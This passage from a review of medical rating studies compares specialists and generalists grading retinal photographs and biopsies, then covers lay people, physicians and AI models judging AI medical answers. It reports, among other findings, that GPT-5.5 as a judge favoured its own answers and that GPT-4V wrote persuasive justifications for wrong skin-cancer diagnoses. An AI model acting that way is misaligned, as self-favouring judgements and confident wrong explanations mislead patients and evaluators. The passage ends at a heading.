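Liu, Rajamanickam and colleagues (2019) compared the professions directly in *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, but with only one reader from each. An optometrist, a general ophthalmologist and a retinal specialist graded 100 cases from a clinic in Massachusetts. All three considered 65 of the cases clear enough to grade, and each pair of readers agreed on severity in 83% to 91% of those. The other two readers caught all seven cases in which the specialist saw disease serious enough to need early attention. The readers differed more over which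 photographs were usable. The general ophthalmologist rejected 27% of the cases as ungradable, the optometrist 17% and the specialist 3%. Because patients with ungradable photographs normally need an examination, the two non-specialists would have sent more people to the eye clinic unnecessarily.

A newer study with more readers also found little difference. In *Examining the Visual Search Behaviour of Experts*, Murphy, Armitage and colleagues (2025) gave 15 optometrists and 8 ophthalmologists with retinal training 20 photographs each. The optometrists chose the exact grade 65.3% of the time and the ophthalmologists 63.8%. The two groups were about equally good at deciding who needed referral (85.7% and 87.5%). But the ophthalmologists did better on proliferative disease, the most dangerous grade, identifying 86.7% of cases while the optometrists identified 66.7%.

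The Polish study by Grzybowski and colleagues shows how much specialists can differ from one another. Poland has never had a national screening programme, and the three retinal specialists in the study had no extensive experience of grading screening photographs. They graded 670 eyes from 335 patients. Measured against the final grade for each eye, their kappas were 0.52, 0.78 and 0.61. These figures overstate their agreement, because the final grade was usually the majority vote of the same three specialists. When the researchers compared the specialists with each other, the average kappas ranged from 0.31 to 0.40. The specialists agreed much better on the simpler question of whether to refer, giving the same answer for 309 of the 335 patients.

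### Readers of biopsies

In *Review by urological pathologists improves the accuracy of Gleason grading* (2015), Nakai, Tanaka and colleagues followed general pathologists at two Japanese hospitals for two years, enrolling 755 patients. The general pathologists graded each prostate biopsy, then two urological pathologists graded it again without seeing the first result and sent back their own diagnosis.

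| Six-month period | Same Gleason score as specialists | Too low | Too high | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 47.5% | 35.1% | 18.1% | 0.55 |
| Second | 62.6% | 23.1% | 14.3% | 0.68 |
| Third | 76.9% | 11.9% | 14.1% | 0.81 |
| Fourth | 78.7% | 16.4% | 4.9% | 0.84 |

The general pathologists also missed fewer cancers in the second year. The specialists found cancer in 6.5% of the patients whom the general pathologists had diagnosed as cancer-free or merely suspicious during the first year, and in 1.4% during the second. The improvement is large, but the study had no control group, and the general pathologists could have learned from other sources in that time. A new version of the grading rules had appeared in 2005, just before the study began, and Nakai and colleagues suspect the general pathologists were not yet using it.

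*Low-risk prostate lesions* (Semsarian, Ma and colleagues, 2023) summarises an earlier Swedish experiment by Egevad and colleagues that had far more readers. In 2001, 73 pathologists and 12 trainees each graded 20 images that an expert panel had already graded. Of the 1,700 gradings, 70.5% matched the panel, 22.5% were too low and 7.0% were too high. The participants then received a teaching set of 40 illustrated examples. On a second round of 20 images, 86.6% of their gradings were correct, 9.4% were too low and 4.1% were too high.

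For breast biopsies, the best-known comparison is the 2015 study by Elmore and colleagues. In the wider project, as described in *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures*, three experienced pathologists diagnosed 240 cases independently and settled their differences in meetings and webinars. Pathologists who regularly read breast biopsies then diagnosed 60 of the cases each. According to *Progress in Medicine* (2015), Elmore's participants agreed with the experienced pathologists 96% of the time on invasive cancer but only 48% of the time on atypia. Atypia is abnormal cells that are not cancer but may signal a higher risk of it.

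### Where disagreement gathers

Pathologists can nearly always recognise invasive breast cancer, and readers of eye photographs can nearly always recognise a healthy retina. Most disagreement concerns what lies between. The counts published by Krause and colleagues show how often a majority of each group of three matched the adjudicated grade:

| Adjudicated grade | Photographs | Ophthalmologists | Retinal specialists before discussion |
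|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 1,475 | 97% | 99% |
| Mild | 125 | 30% | 50% |
| Moderate | 144 | 65% | 82% |
| Severe | 50 | 82% | 72% |
| Proliferative | 16 | 81% | 94% |

Both groups did worst on mild disease, where the only sign may be a few red dots. In Murphy's study, however, the hardest grade was moderate, which readers identified 37.5% of the time. The Polish specialists all agreed on only 2 of the 36 patients whose final grade was above mild.

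In the Gleason studies, agreement was similarly weak on intermediate cases. In the first six months of Nakai's study, the general pathologists matched the specialists on 19 of 34 cancers with a score of 6 and 13 of 17 with a score of 8 or more, but on only 6 of 29 with a score of 7, where they also had to decide between 3 + 4 and 4 + 3. Specialists find such cases hard too. Semsarian and colleagues describe an experiment in which 11 specialists graded 17 images of textbook patterns with a kappa of 0.76, but 17 images near the boundary between patterns 3 and 4 with a kappa of only 0.27.

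Some of the disagreement over middle grades arises because they have a neighbour on each side, while end grades have only one. Disease also varies continuously, so some cases will fall on any boundary between grades. Many of these disagreements have no effect on treatment. *Digital Pathology Allows for Global Second Opinions for Urologic Malignancies* cites a study in which specialist reviewers disagreed with the Gleason score in 44% of cases, but their review would have changed treatment for only 10% of patients.

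A clinic that tested its family doctor mainly on clear cases would therefore learn little about how well the doctor judges cases that need a specialist.

### Whether generalists grade too low

Several studies of Gleason grading suggest that general pathologists grade cancers too low. Participants in Egevad's study were about three times as likely to grade too low as too high. Nakai and colleagues cite similar results, including those of 29 German pathologists who graded 38.9% of samples too low and 15.4% too high.

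There are exceptions. In a Welsh study that Semsarian and colleagues include, 24 pathologists graded cancers that specialists had scored 5 or 6, and rated 23% of them too high and 11% too low. In Muhammad Ali's dataset from Iraq, one of the two general pathologists chose both the lowest and highest categories more often than the other did. On almost the same set of slides, one called 208 benign and 86 grade group 5, while the other called 164 benign and 41 grade group 5.

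A larger comparison helps to explain the mixture. *Methodology for tissue sample collection within a translational sub-study* reports the grades that local pathologists and a central specialist gave to 1,854 men in a trial of treatment for localised prostate cancer. They gave the same grade to 886 men. The specialist's grade was higher for 611 and lower for 357, so the local grades tended to be too low by the specialist's standard. But the direction of disagreement depended on the local grade. The specialist often raised grades of group 1, which could not be lowered because it is the lowest group. When local pathologists chose group 3, the specialist lowered the grade for 193 men and raised it for only 57. Random error alone would produce some of this movement towards the middle.

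Changing standards probably account for part of the overall lean. In one study reviewed by Semsarian and colleagues, two specialists regraded 23 biopsies they had graded about ten years earlier, without seeing their old results. They raised 8 grades and lowered 2. Official revisions in 2005 and 2014 then widened the definition of pattern 4, which pushed grades higher still. A general pathologist who learned the older rules will seem to underestimate cancer even when applying them perfectly.

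Specialists as well as generalists sometimes grade eye photographs too low. In Krause's study, the ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the adjudicated grade in 193 cases and was too low in 114 of them. The retinal specialists' majority grade differed in 113 cases and was too low in 97. Whether the grade was too low or too high depended mostly on the type of mistake. Nearly all the errors from missed microaneurysms made the grade too low, while 33 of the 39 errors involving dust and other artefacts made it too high.

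The way a study selects its patients can also make grading errors appear to lean in one direction. *Examining the Role of Telemedicine in Diabetic Retinopathy* (Land, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes a Texas programme in which remote readers' large errors were mostly overestimates. But the comparison covered patients whom the clinic had examined because of the remote reading, so it was less likely to include people whose disease the readers had seriously underestimated.

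### Training, title and repeat consistency

Practice at the particular grading task seems to predict skill better than a professional title does. The Polish specialists, who lacked that practice, often disagreed. Liu's optometrist had worked in a large screening programme for several years longer than the other two readers, and was in some respects steadier than the general ophthalmologist. Murphy and colleagues found no relationship between accuracy and years of clinical experience. Semsarian and colleagues include a British study in which 8 urological specialists matched the consensus on low-grade cancers less often (70%) than 32 other pathologists did (82%), although this rests on only five cases.

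Short courses can have large effects. Besides Egevad's 40 images, Nakai and colleagues cite a Japanese experiment in which a 40-minute lecture raised agreement on Gleason scores from 55.7% to 68.4%, and an illustrated atlas produced a similar gain in another group. These before-and-after comparisons were made soon after the teaching, so they don't show how long the benefit lasts. People without medical training in the field may need longer training. Liu and colleagues describe one study in which nurses and photographers reached only fair agreement on retinopathy after a two-day course, and another in which non-physicians agreed well with retinal specialists after a year of rigorous training.

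Training may work partly by giving everyone the same rules. *Atypical Ductal Hyperplasia at the Margin of Lumpectomy* tabulates older studies of borderline breast lesions. Five pathologists in one study never reached a unanimous diagnosis, whereas six who had first received standard criteria and instruction were unanimous on 58% of their slides. The comparison is loose because the slides were different, but it suggests that some apparent gaps in skill are differences in definition, which are easier to fix.

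Muhammad Ali and colleagues warn that countries and clinics distinguish general from urological pathologists differently. One of their general pathologists had 22 years of experience and a special interest in the prostate, while their urological pathologist had 6 years.

Experts may also be more consistent when they unknowingly see the same case twice. Liu and colleagues hid ten duplicates among their 100 cases. When judging whether the patient had some other eye disease and how soon to refer, the retinal specialist gave the same answer 90% of the time, while the optometrist and the general ophthalmologist each did so 60% of the time. That is a difference of three cases, which could easily be chance. When grading the severity of retinopathy, the specialist was 90% consistent, the optometrist 80% and the general ophthalmologist 50%. Some of the general ophthalmologist's inconsistency came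 from calling so many photographs ungradable.

When pathologists re-read the same breast biopsies after six months, they repeated their own diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer but only 53% for atypia, according to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*. Elmore's pathologists matched the experts on atypia 48% of the time, so they may have agreed with the experts almost as often as they would have agreed with their own earlier diagnoses.

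### When specialists set the standard

Nearly all of these studies score generalists by how well they match specialists, so if the two groups merely follow different conventions, the whole difference counts as generalist error. In Nakai's study, for example, the specialists could not be marked wrong because there was no other standard. To find out whether specialists see more or only agree with each other, researchers have to check both groups' grades against patient outcomes.

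Nagpal, Foote and colleagues (2019) studied slides from 331 men who had had their prostates removed, in *Development and validation of a deep learning algorithm for improving Gleason scoring*. On average, 29 general pathologists matched the specialists' grade group 61% of the time, and an algorithm matched it 70% of the time. The researchers then measured how well each set of grades predicted whose cancer would return or progress, using the C-index, a version of AUC for events that happen at different times. The specialists' grades scored 0.69, the algorithm's 0.65 and the general pathologists' a median of 0.63.

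So the specialists' grades contained more information about the disease, but the advantage was modest and may exaggerate the value of specialist training. At least three other pathologists had reviewed each slide before the specialist did, and the specialist could read their comments, while the general pathologists had no such help.

Other outcome studies are less favourable to experts. *Tumor evolution metrics predict recurrence beyond 10 years* compares the original pathologists' grades with a specialist's regrades for the same men, who had high-risk or locally advanced cancer. Neither set of grades showed a statistically significant trend with recurrence, while an algorithm's grades did. However, almost all the men had high scores, so there was less variation for any grader to detect. In *Automated Gleason grading of prostate cancer tissue microarrays via deep learning*, two expert pathologists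 agreed on 19 cases with a Gleason score of 7 and disagreed on 50. Neither expert's grades significantly separated the survival of low-risk and intermediate-risk patients.

The largest of these studies, *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading* (Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues, 2021), compared an algorithm with the original pathology reports of 1,517 men in Austria, 53 of whom later died of prostate cancer. The algorithm's C-index for these deaths was 0.87 and the reports' was 0.79. The comparison somewhat favored the algorithm, because the researchers had fitted its risk score to deaths in the same group of patients, leaving out one patient at a time. Still, the pathologists had put 436 men in grade groups 3 to 5, and the algorithm placed 181 of these in its two lowest risk groups. None of the 181 died of prostate cancer during the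 study. If the pathologists' grades had been the reference standard, all 181 would have counted as the algorithm's mistakes.

Surgery offers another check on biopsy grades, because a removed prostate contains far more tissue than a needle biopsy. In *Diagnostic significance of reassessment of prostate biopsy specimens by experienced urological pathologists*, specialists regraded 1,325 biopsies. They changed 34.1% of the grades, and four in five of the changes were upward. Among 65 men whose grade was raised and who then had surgery, the specialists' biopsy grade matched the grade of the removed prostate in 49.2% of cases, while the original grade matched in 12.3%. The operations took place at the specialists' own hospital, so colleagues with the same grading habits may have graded the removed prostates, which could explain some of the agreement.

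None of the eye studies described here followed patients to find out whose grades best predicted vision loss, so that question remains unanswered for retinopathy.

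## How lay people, general doctors and specialists rate AI medical answers

A pathologist grading a biopsy chooses from a short list of grades, but someone judging written medical advice has no such list. The advice may be fluent, be partly right or omit the most important point. Researchers have asked members of the public, general physicians and specialists to judge such advice, but none of the studies described here had all three groups judge the same answers.

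### Lay people and inaccurate answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply to health queries, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them. Four physicians marked each AI answer "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" for accuracy. An answer counted as high accuracy if nobody chose "No" and no more than two physicians chose "Maybe". 56% of the answers met this standard, and the other 44% were classed as low accuracy. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is far weaker than current models, so the study is evidence about how people judge answers, not about how good AI answers are now.

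About 100 people took part in each of three online experiments. Each participant read ten questions, each with one answer drawn at random from a pool of 30 answers by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time for all three kinds of answer, and their confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

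In the second experiment, participants judged the answers themselves without knowing their source. The figures are average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, except in the first row.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
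| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

The low-accuracy AI answers did slightly better than the doctors' answers on every measure, although only the difference in understanding was statistically significant. If we treat high-accuracy AI answers as correct and low-accuracy ones as wrong, lay people accepted 95% of the correct answers and 87% of the wrong ones. That gives an AUC of (1 + 0.95 − 0.87) / 2 = 0.54, barely better than guessing. Even this may overstate how well they could tell the two apart, because the two sets of answers were to different questions, and some of the gap could come from the questions.

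The reference standard is not very reliable, however. Three "Maybe" marks and one "Yes" were enough for an answer to count as low accuracy, so some of these answers may have contained nothing that any physician called wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When three of the four rated the doctors' answers as well, they scored the AI answers significantly lower than the doctors' for accuracy and completeness. Six other physicians rated both sets without knowing the source and found no significant difference. Because the two groups were different people, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the source, but some answers may have been rated low accuracy partly because an AI wrote them. Lay people who accepted those answers would have been less mistaken than the figures indicate.

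The doctors' answers were also not a high standard for comparison. They were short replies on a website, and some were hard to follow. One, about taping an athlete's fingers, had several misspellings. Participants understood and trusted the doctors' answers least, so ease of reading may explain part of their preference for the AI. The participants also only imagined being the patient, and most were between 18 and 49.

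In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI help, regardless of who had really written them. The labels made little difference overall. Participants trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when these were labelled as a doctor's, but the label did not raise their trust in low-accuracy answers. This might mean lay people sense some difference in quality, but it could easily be chance, because the researchers compared many ratings and labels.

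### Specialists judging questions in their own field

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, recruited much stronger judges. They sampled a week of queries from June 2026 to OpenEvidence, an AI tool that US physicians use to look up clinical questions, and had an AI model reword them lightly to protect privacy. The final set contained 620 questions in 30 specialties. One question was how soon after childbirth to repeat a blood sugar test in a patient with prediabetes. OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each answered every question.

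A total of 149 practising physicians from 36 states made 1,156 comparisons on questions in their own specialties. They saw two answers side by side in identical formatting, without the names of the systems. For each of five qualities, they said whether one answer was much better or somewhat better, or the two were about equal. The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost.

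| | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence ranked first on all five qualities and GPT-5.5 ranked last, but many comparisons were ties. On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of their comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and rated the two as tied in about 40%. Counting only "much better" verdicts reduced OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy to 9.6 points.

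OpenEvidence had its largest lead in source quality, even though the table's figures come from 100 physicians who saw the answers without citations and could judge the sources only from what the text mentioned. A good overall impression of an answer may have raised their ratings of qualities they couldn't see. The other 49 physicians, who also saw the citations, gave OpenEvidence an even larger lead in source quality, 59.3 points. Feng and colleagues treated that result as secondary because the style of the citations might reveal which system had written the answer.

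These specialists also tended to prefer longer answers. Claude's win difference for accuracy was +7.1 when its answer was longer and −20.9 when it was shorter. Gemini's fell from +6.1 to −25.5. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, which may partly explain its poor results. A longer answer can deserve a higher mark because it leaves less out, but it can also contain more mistakes, and a physician in a hurry might miss them. The median time for reading two answers and rating all five qualities was 127 seconds. OpenEvidence led whether its answer was longer or shorter, so length alone can't explain its win.

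### How often matched specialists agreed

When two physicians judged the same pair of answers in the same format, their ratings were within one point of each other on the five-point scale between 74.1% and 76.9% of the time, depending on the quality being judged. This counted as agreement, so a physician who thought the answers about equal agreed both with a colleague who thought the first somewhat better and with one who thought the second somewhat better. Two people who picked from the five options at random would agree 52% of the time by this definition, and more often if they favoured the middle of the scale.

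The kappas were much less impressive, ranging from 0.23 to 0.38 for four of the qualities and falling to 0.09 for verifiability. Feng and colleagues describe the kappas for those four as "moderate to high", which seems generous. The figures are also rough. Each question received about two ratings, spread over six possible pairs of systems and two formats, so few physicians can have judged the same pair of answers in the same format.

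A matched specialist's verdict on one pair of answers is therefore weak evidence by itself. The study could rank the systems because it averaged over a thousand such verdicts, and random differences between physicians largely cancel out in an average. A clinic could also use a nephrologist to choose between two AI systems, but the nephrologist would need to judge many answers first.

OpenEvidence, which had an interest in the outcome, helped to plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. The researchers had no affiliation with the company, fixed their analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. They may be unusually keen on AI, or on OpenEvidence. About half had an account with the company, and they gave it a larger lead in accuracy (33.8 points) than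 those without one did (22.6 points). OpenEvidence won in both groups, so familiarity explains at most part of the result, but this comparison can't show how the other 98.8% would have voted.

### AI judges on the same answers

Feng and colleagues also asked the three general-purpose models to judge the pairs that the physicians had seen, again with the systems' names hidden. The AI judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but much less about how the rest ranked. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and 0 when the rankings agree on as many pairs of systems as they disagree on. Averaged over the five qualities, Gemini scored 0.47, Claude 0.27 and GPT-5.5 −0.20. A jury combining all three scored −0.07.

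A judge who always put OpenEvidence first and ranked the other three systems at random would average a tau of 0.5, and none of the AI judges beat that. With only four systems, however, swapping two neighbours lowers tau by 0.33, and the physicians rated some of the systems almost equally. Claude and Gemini were 0.6 points apart on accuracy, so an AI judge that reversed them may not have made a mistake. GPT-5.5's judgements are harder to excuse because it favoured its own answers, most strongly on accuracy and clinical utility.

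The AI judges also reported wider margins than the physicians did, which the researchers call overconfidence. This may be partly because the instructions reserved ties for "genuinely indistinguishable answers". The models also had little room to reason before answering and used an untuned prompt, so other AI judges might do better. The study compared overall rankings, so it doesn't show whether an AI judge agrees with a specialist on a single pair of answers less often than a second specialist would.

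### The opposite result from another group of physicians

In the same month, *Nature Medicine* published a study by Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues in which the general-purpose models beat the specialised tools. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that such research has caused heated debate.

The journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) shows that the first draft had no human judges. It relied on test questions, including some from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The AI model GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench answers. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had made HealthBench, the grader and one of the leading systems. Vishwanath and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with a panel of three models from different companies. They also added 100 real queries from clinicians at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, and asked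 12 physicians to score the answers without knowing which system had written them.

Each answer received three sets of scores on average. Gemini scored 3.62 out of 4, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52, while Google's AI Overviews scored 3.27 and two tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, scored 3.24 and 3.17. All 12 physicians ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools. The systems did not differ significantly in the harmful or invented content that the physicians flagged.

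The results may conflict because Feng's judges were specialists in the subject of each question, while Vishwanath's are not known to have been. But the studies differed in many other ways, most of which Feng and colleagues point out.

| | Feng and colleagues | Vishwanath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 620 from OpenEvidence users | 100 from users of one hospital system's private version of ChatGPT |
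| Judges | 149 physicians in 36 states | 12 physicians at one institution |
| Match with specialty | Yes | None known |
| Task | Compare two answers | Score one answer from 1 to 4 |
| Qualities judged | Accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability, completeness | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Direct software connection | Web browser |

The teams probably tested different versions of the general-purpose models as well, and the wording of the prompts can change how such models perform.

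Several of these differences could have favoured the winner. Clinicians may take different kinds of question to different tools, and in each study the questions came from users of a product on the winning side. When Feng's physicians judged answers to 187 HealthBench questions instead, OpenEvidence still came first, but its lead in accuracy shrank from 24.7 points to 14.1. The qualities each study rated also matter. OpenEvidence scored only 2.84 for clarity in Vishwanath's study. If its overall score of 3.24 is a simple average, it must have averaged about 3.37 on the other three qualities. Feng's study did not rate clarity, but its five qualities included source quality and verifiability, on which a tool built around medical literature might do well.

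Feng's AI judges are some evidence that expertise isn't the whole explanation. They were general-purpose models, but they also generally ranked OpenEvidence first when they saw the same answers. This suggests that something about the questions, the answers or the method favoured OpenEvidence even when the judges weren't specialists.

Neither team randomly assigned each answer in a single set to physicians inside or outside the relevant specialty, so neither could isolate the effect of expertise. Even with random assignment, researchers would need an independent answer key or patient outcomes to tell which group was right.

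### Where lay people and specialists agreed

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE, Google's language model for medical conversations, with 20 primary care physicians. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios, and each actor consulted AMIE and one of the physicians by text chat without knowing which was which. The actors rated AMIE significantly better on 25 of 26 measures. Three specialists per case then read the conversations, diagnoses and treatment plans, and they also rated AMIE significantly better, on 30 of 32 measures.

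The matching totals don't show that the specialists' training added little, because the actors and specialists filled in different questionnaires and may not have agreed case by case. In this study, AMIE both communicated better and diagnosed more accurately than the physicians, so an actor could have reached the right overall verdict by responding to warmth and fluency alone. The same actor might be badly misled by a system that communicated well but diagnosed badly.

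Only the specialists could judge the medical content, and they found no significant difference between AMIE and the physicians on two medical measures: whether the advice on escalating the patient's care was appropriate, and whether the conversation was free of invented information. The actors' one exception was acknowledging mistakes, which arose in only 46 cases. Tu and colleagues add that the physicians were not used to consulting by live text chat, and that AMIE's longer, more structured messages may have looked more carefully written. This could have influenced either group's ratings.

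Better systems may also be harder for doctors to tell apart. *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked 37 physicians with different levels of expertise to score and rank analyses of nine clinical cases, some written by physicians and others by AI models. Models with better results on standard medical tests seemed more capable to the evaluators, but further improvements in those results made less and less difference. The top models may differ in ways that a case analysis does not reveal, or the tests may reward skills that matter little in a real diagnosis. The physicians in Feng's study also struggled to tell strong models apart, and judged Gemini and Claude about equally accurate in roughly 45% of comparisons.

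### What a general check misses

Lay people in Shekar's study decided whether an answer was valid, and Feng's physicians decided which of two answers was more accurate. Both questions are general and leave the judge to work out what might be wrong. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) show how much a judge can miss when asked such a general question. They submitted 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google in September 2026 and studied its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. GPT-4.1 then graded the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question.

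One general criterion was that the answer should contain no factually incorrect information. It applied to 861 overviews, and 93.4% of them passed. For 2,065 overviews, the physicians had also named at least one specific claim that a good answer should avoid. One such claim was that a drug that can become toxic within days needs blood-level checks only every two weeks. Of these overviews, 22.2% contained at least one of the named errors. Among overviews that had passed the general criterion, 28% did.

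The second figure is higher than the first, so passing the general check offered no visible protection, although the two figures cover different sets of questions. The same AI judge did all the grading, and it missed errors when looking for anything incorrect but caught them when it had a description of what to look for. Similarly, a family doctor checking an answer about an unfamiliar drug might accept a reasonable-sounding two-week interval unless a nephrologist had warned that it was too long.

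These percentages depend on GPT-4.1's grading. When checked against physicians' grades, GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.707, slightly higher than the 0.681 the physicians achieved against one another. But that check used only the general criteria that many HealthBench questions share and did not test how reliably GPT-4.1 recognises the specific errors, so the 22.2% and 28% are less certain than they look.

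Of the points the overviews lost for accuracy, 89% were for leaving out something the physicians expected and 11% were for stating something wrong. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and only 21.6% for completeness. The marking scheme partly explains the omissions, because about 70% of the criteria described content to include, and physicians had written them with longer answers in mind. Omissions were less common where they would have been most dangerous. In 413 emergency questions, 94.9% of the overviews told the user to seek care with appropriate urgency.

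Citations did not help identify the better overviews. By the researchers' corrected estimate, the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements checked. An overview's score for accuracy and completeness was almost unrelated to how well its sources supported it (a correlation of 0.01), and overviews with no citations scored about the same as the rest. In this sample, a lay judge could therefore learn almost nothing about whether an answer was right from the fact that it listed sources.

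A judge can look up a false statement, but to notice an omission, the judge has to know already what the answer should have contained. Comparing two answers can help, since one may include a warning that the other lacks. This may be one reason why Feng's physicians favoured longer answers. If both answers leave out the same warning, a judge who has never heard of the danger will probably pass them both.

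## What happens when the AI is wrong and sounds convincing

A convincing wrong answer can change what a judge believes, and ratings of the answer don't measure that change. For example, a patient who would have correctly judged a mole harmless may be persuaded that it is cancer. To measure this effect, researchers need to know when the AI is wrong and what people thought before they saw its advice.

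### Skin images with and without explanations

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments, one with 623 lay people and one with 153 primary care doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the journal version from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, also reports the preprint's two main results for lay people.

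After a short lesson on warning signs, each lay participant judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. An AI classifier provided a diagnosis for every image. The researchers used the classifier's real outputs but chose the images so that ten outputs were correct and two were wrong.

Participants received one of four kinds of advice, assigned at random. Some saw only the classifier's prediction and its confidence. Others saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short explanation written by the language model GPT-4V.

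The classifier made the diagnosis and GPT-4V had instructions to justify it, so when the classifier was wrong, GPT-4V argued for a wrong answer. In one case the classifier had labelled an irregular but benign mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V justified the label by citing the mismatch between the mole's two halves. The explanations rarely invented features, but they often relied on ambiguous ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions, which left little room for doubt, may have made the explanations sound more confident.

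Some participants judged each image first without the advice and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, a gain of 6.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 7.4). Nearly all of the gain came from ordinary moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. On melanomas it rose by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance.

Right and wrong advice have very different effects, which the average does not show. The table gives changes in percentage points from the same people's unaided judgements.

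| Advice | AI right | AI wrong | Overall (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 (2.3 to 7.3) |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.1) |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 (3.9 to 8.7) |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 (5.3 to 10.1) |

Columbia's figures for written explanations, "about 13%" and "about 21%", are percentage points, not relative changes. Averaging a gain of 13.4 points on ten images and a loss of 21.1 points on two confirms this, since (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 = 7.65, which matches the overall gain of 7.7.

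Strong evidence shows that wrong advice harms lay people, but the evidence that written explanations make the harm worse is weaker. Compared with a bare prediction, and after adjusting for differences between participants, a written explanation added 5.1 points when the AI was right (−2.4 to 12.6) and subtracted 6.2 points when it was wrong (−13.7 to 1.3). Neither difference is statistically significant alone, but together they widened the gap between right and wrong advice by 11.3 points (1.0 to 21.6), which is only just significant. Written explanations did not differ significantly from heat maps or similar images, whether the AI was right or wrong.

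Lay people also had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists scored the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the classifier was right but the explanation was poor, lay people gained about 9 points more from written explanations than from similar images, and about 11 points more than from heat maps. The written explanations happened to support the right answer in these cases, but lay people can't have been persuaded by the quality of the reasoning.

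### How often the AI has to be right

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the study's senior researchers, told Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that a wrong model hurts performance more than a right one helps it. Advice can therefore do harm on balance even if it is right more often than wrong. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, written explanations break even when:

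p × 13.4 = (1 − p) × 21.1

This gives p = 21.1 / 34.5, or about 61%. The classifier in the experiment was right 83% of the time, so its advice helped overall.

The other three kinds of advice break even when the AI is right between 61% and 63% of the time. Written explanations therefore made little difference to how accurate the AI had to be for its advice to help, but they increased how much the advice could help or hurt. With an AI that was right only half the time, they would lower accuracy by 3.9 points, compared with 3.0 for a bare prediction.

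Wrong advice could cause the larger loss without being more persuasive than right advice, because participants were right about 70% of the time unaided. Right advice could correct only the other 30% of their answers, while wrong advice could spoil 70%. If the two sets of images were equally hard for people, written explanations achieved about 44% of the possible gain and caused about 30% of the possible loss. Someone who always copied the AI would break even only if it was as accurate as they were unaided, at about 70%. The participants' lower break-even point of 61% suggests that they resisted some of the bad advice. But images that fool an AI may also fool people. If so, participants had fewer correct answers to lose on those images, and they resisted bad advice less than these figures suggest.

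The calculation makes several other assumptions:

- The two effects stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes. In practice, people who noticed frequent errors would probably trust it less.
- All mistakes matter equally. If each answer spoiled by wrong advice did twice as much damage as each corrected answer did good, the break-even point would rise to 76%.
- The users resemble these participants. People who do worse unaided have more to gain from the AI and less to lose.

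Each participant also saw only two wrong verdicts, so the loss is a rougher estimate than the gain. The relevant figure for the clinic is the AI's accuracy on the questions its patients bring. A system that is right 90% of the time overall could still fall below 61% on hard questions.

### Whether the doctors resisted

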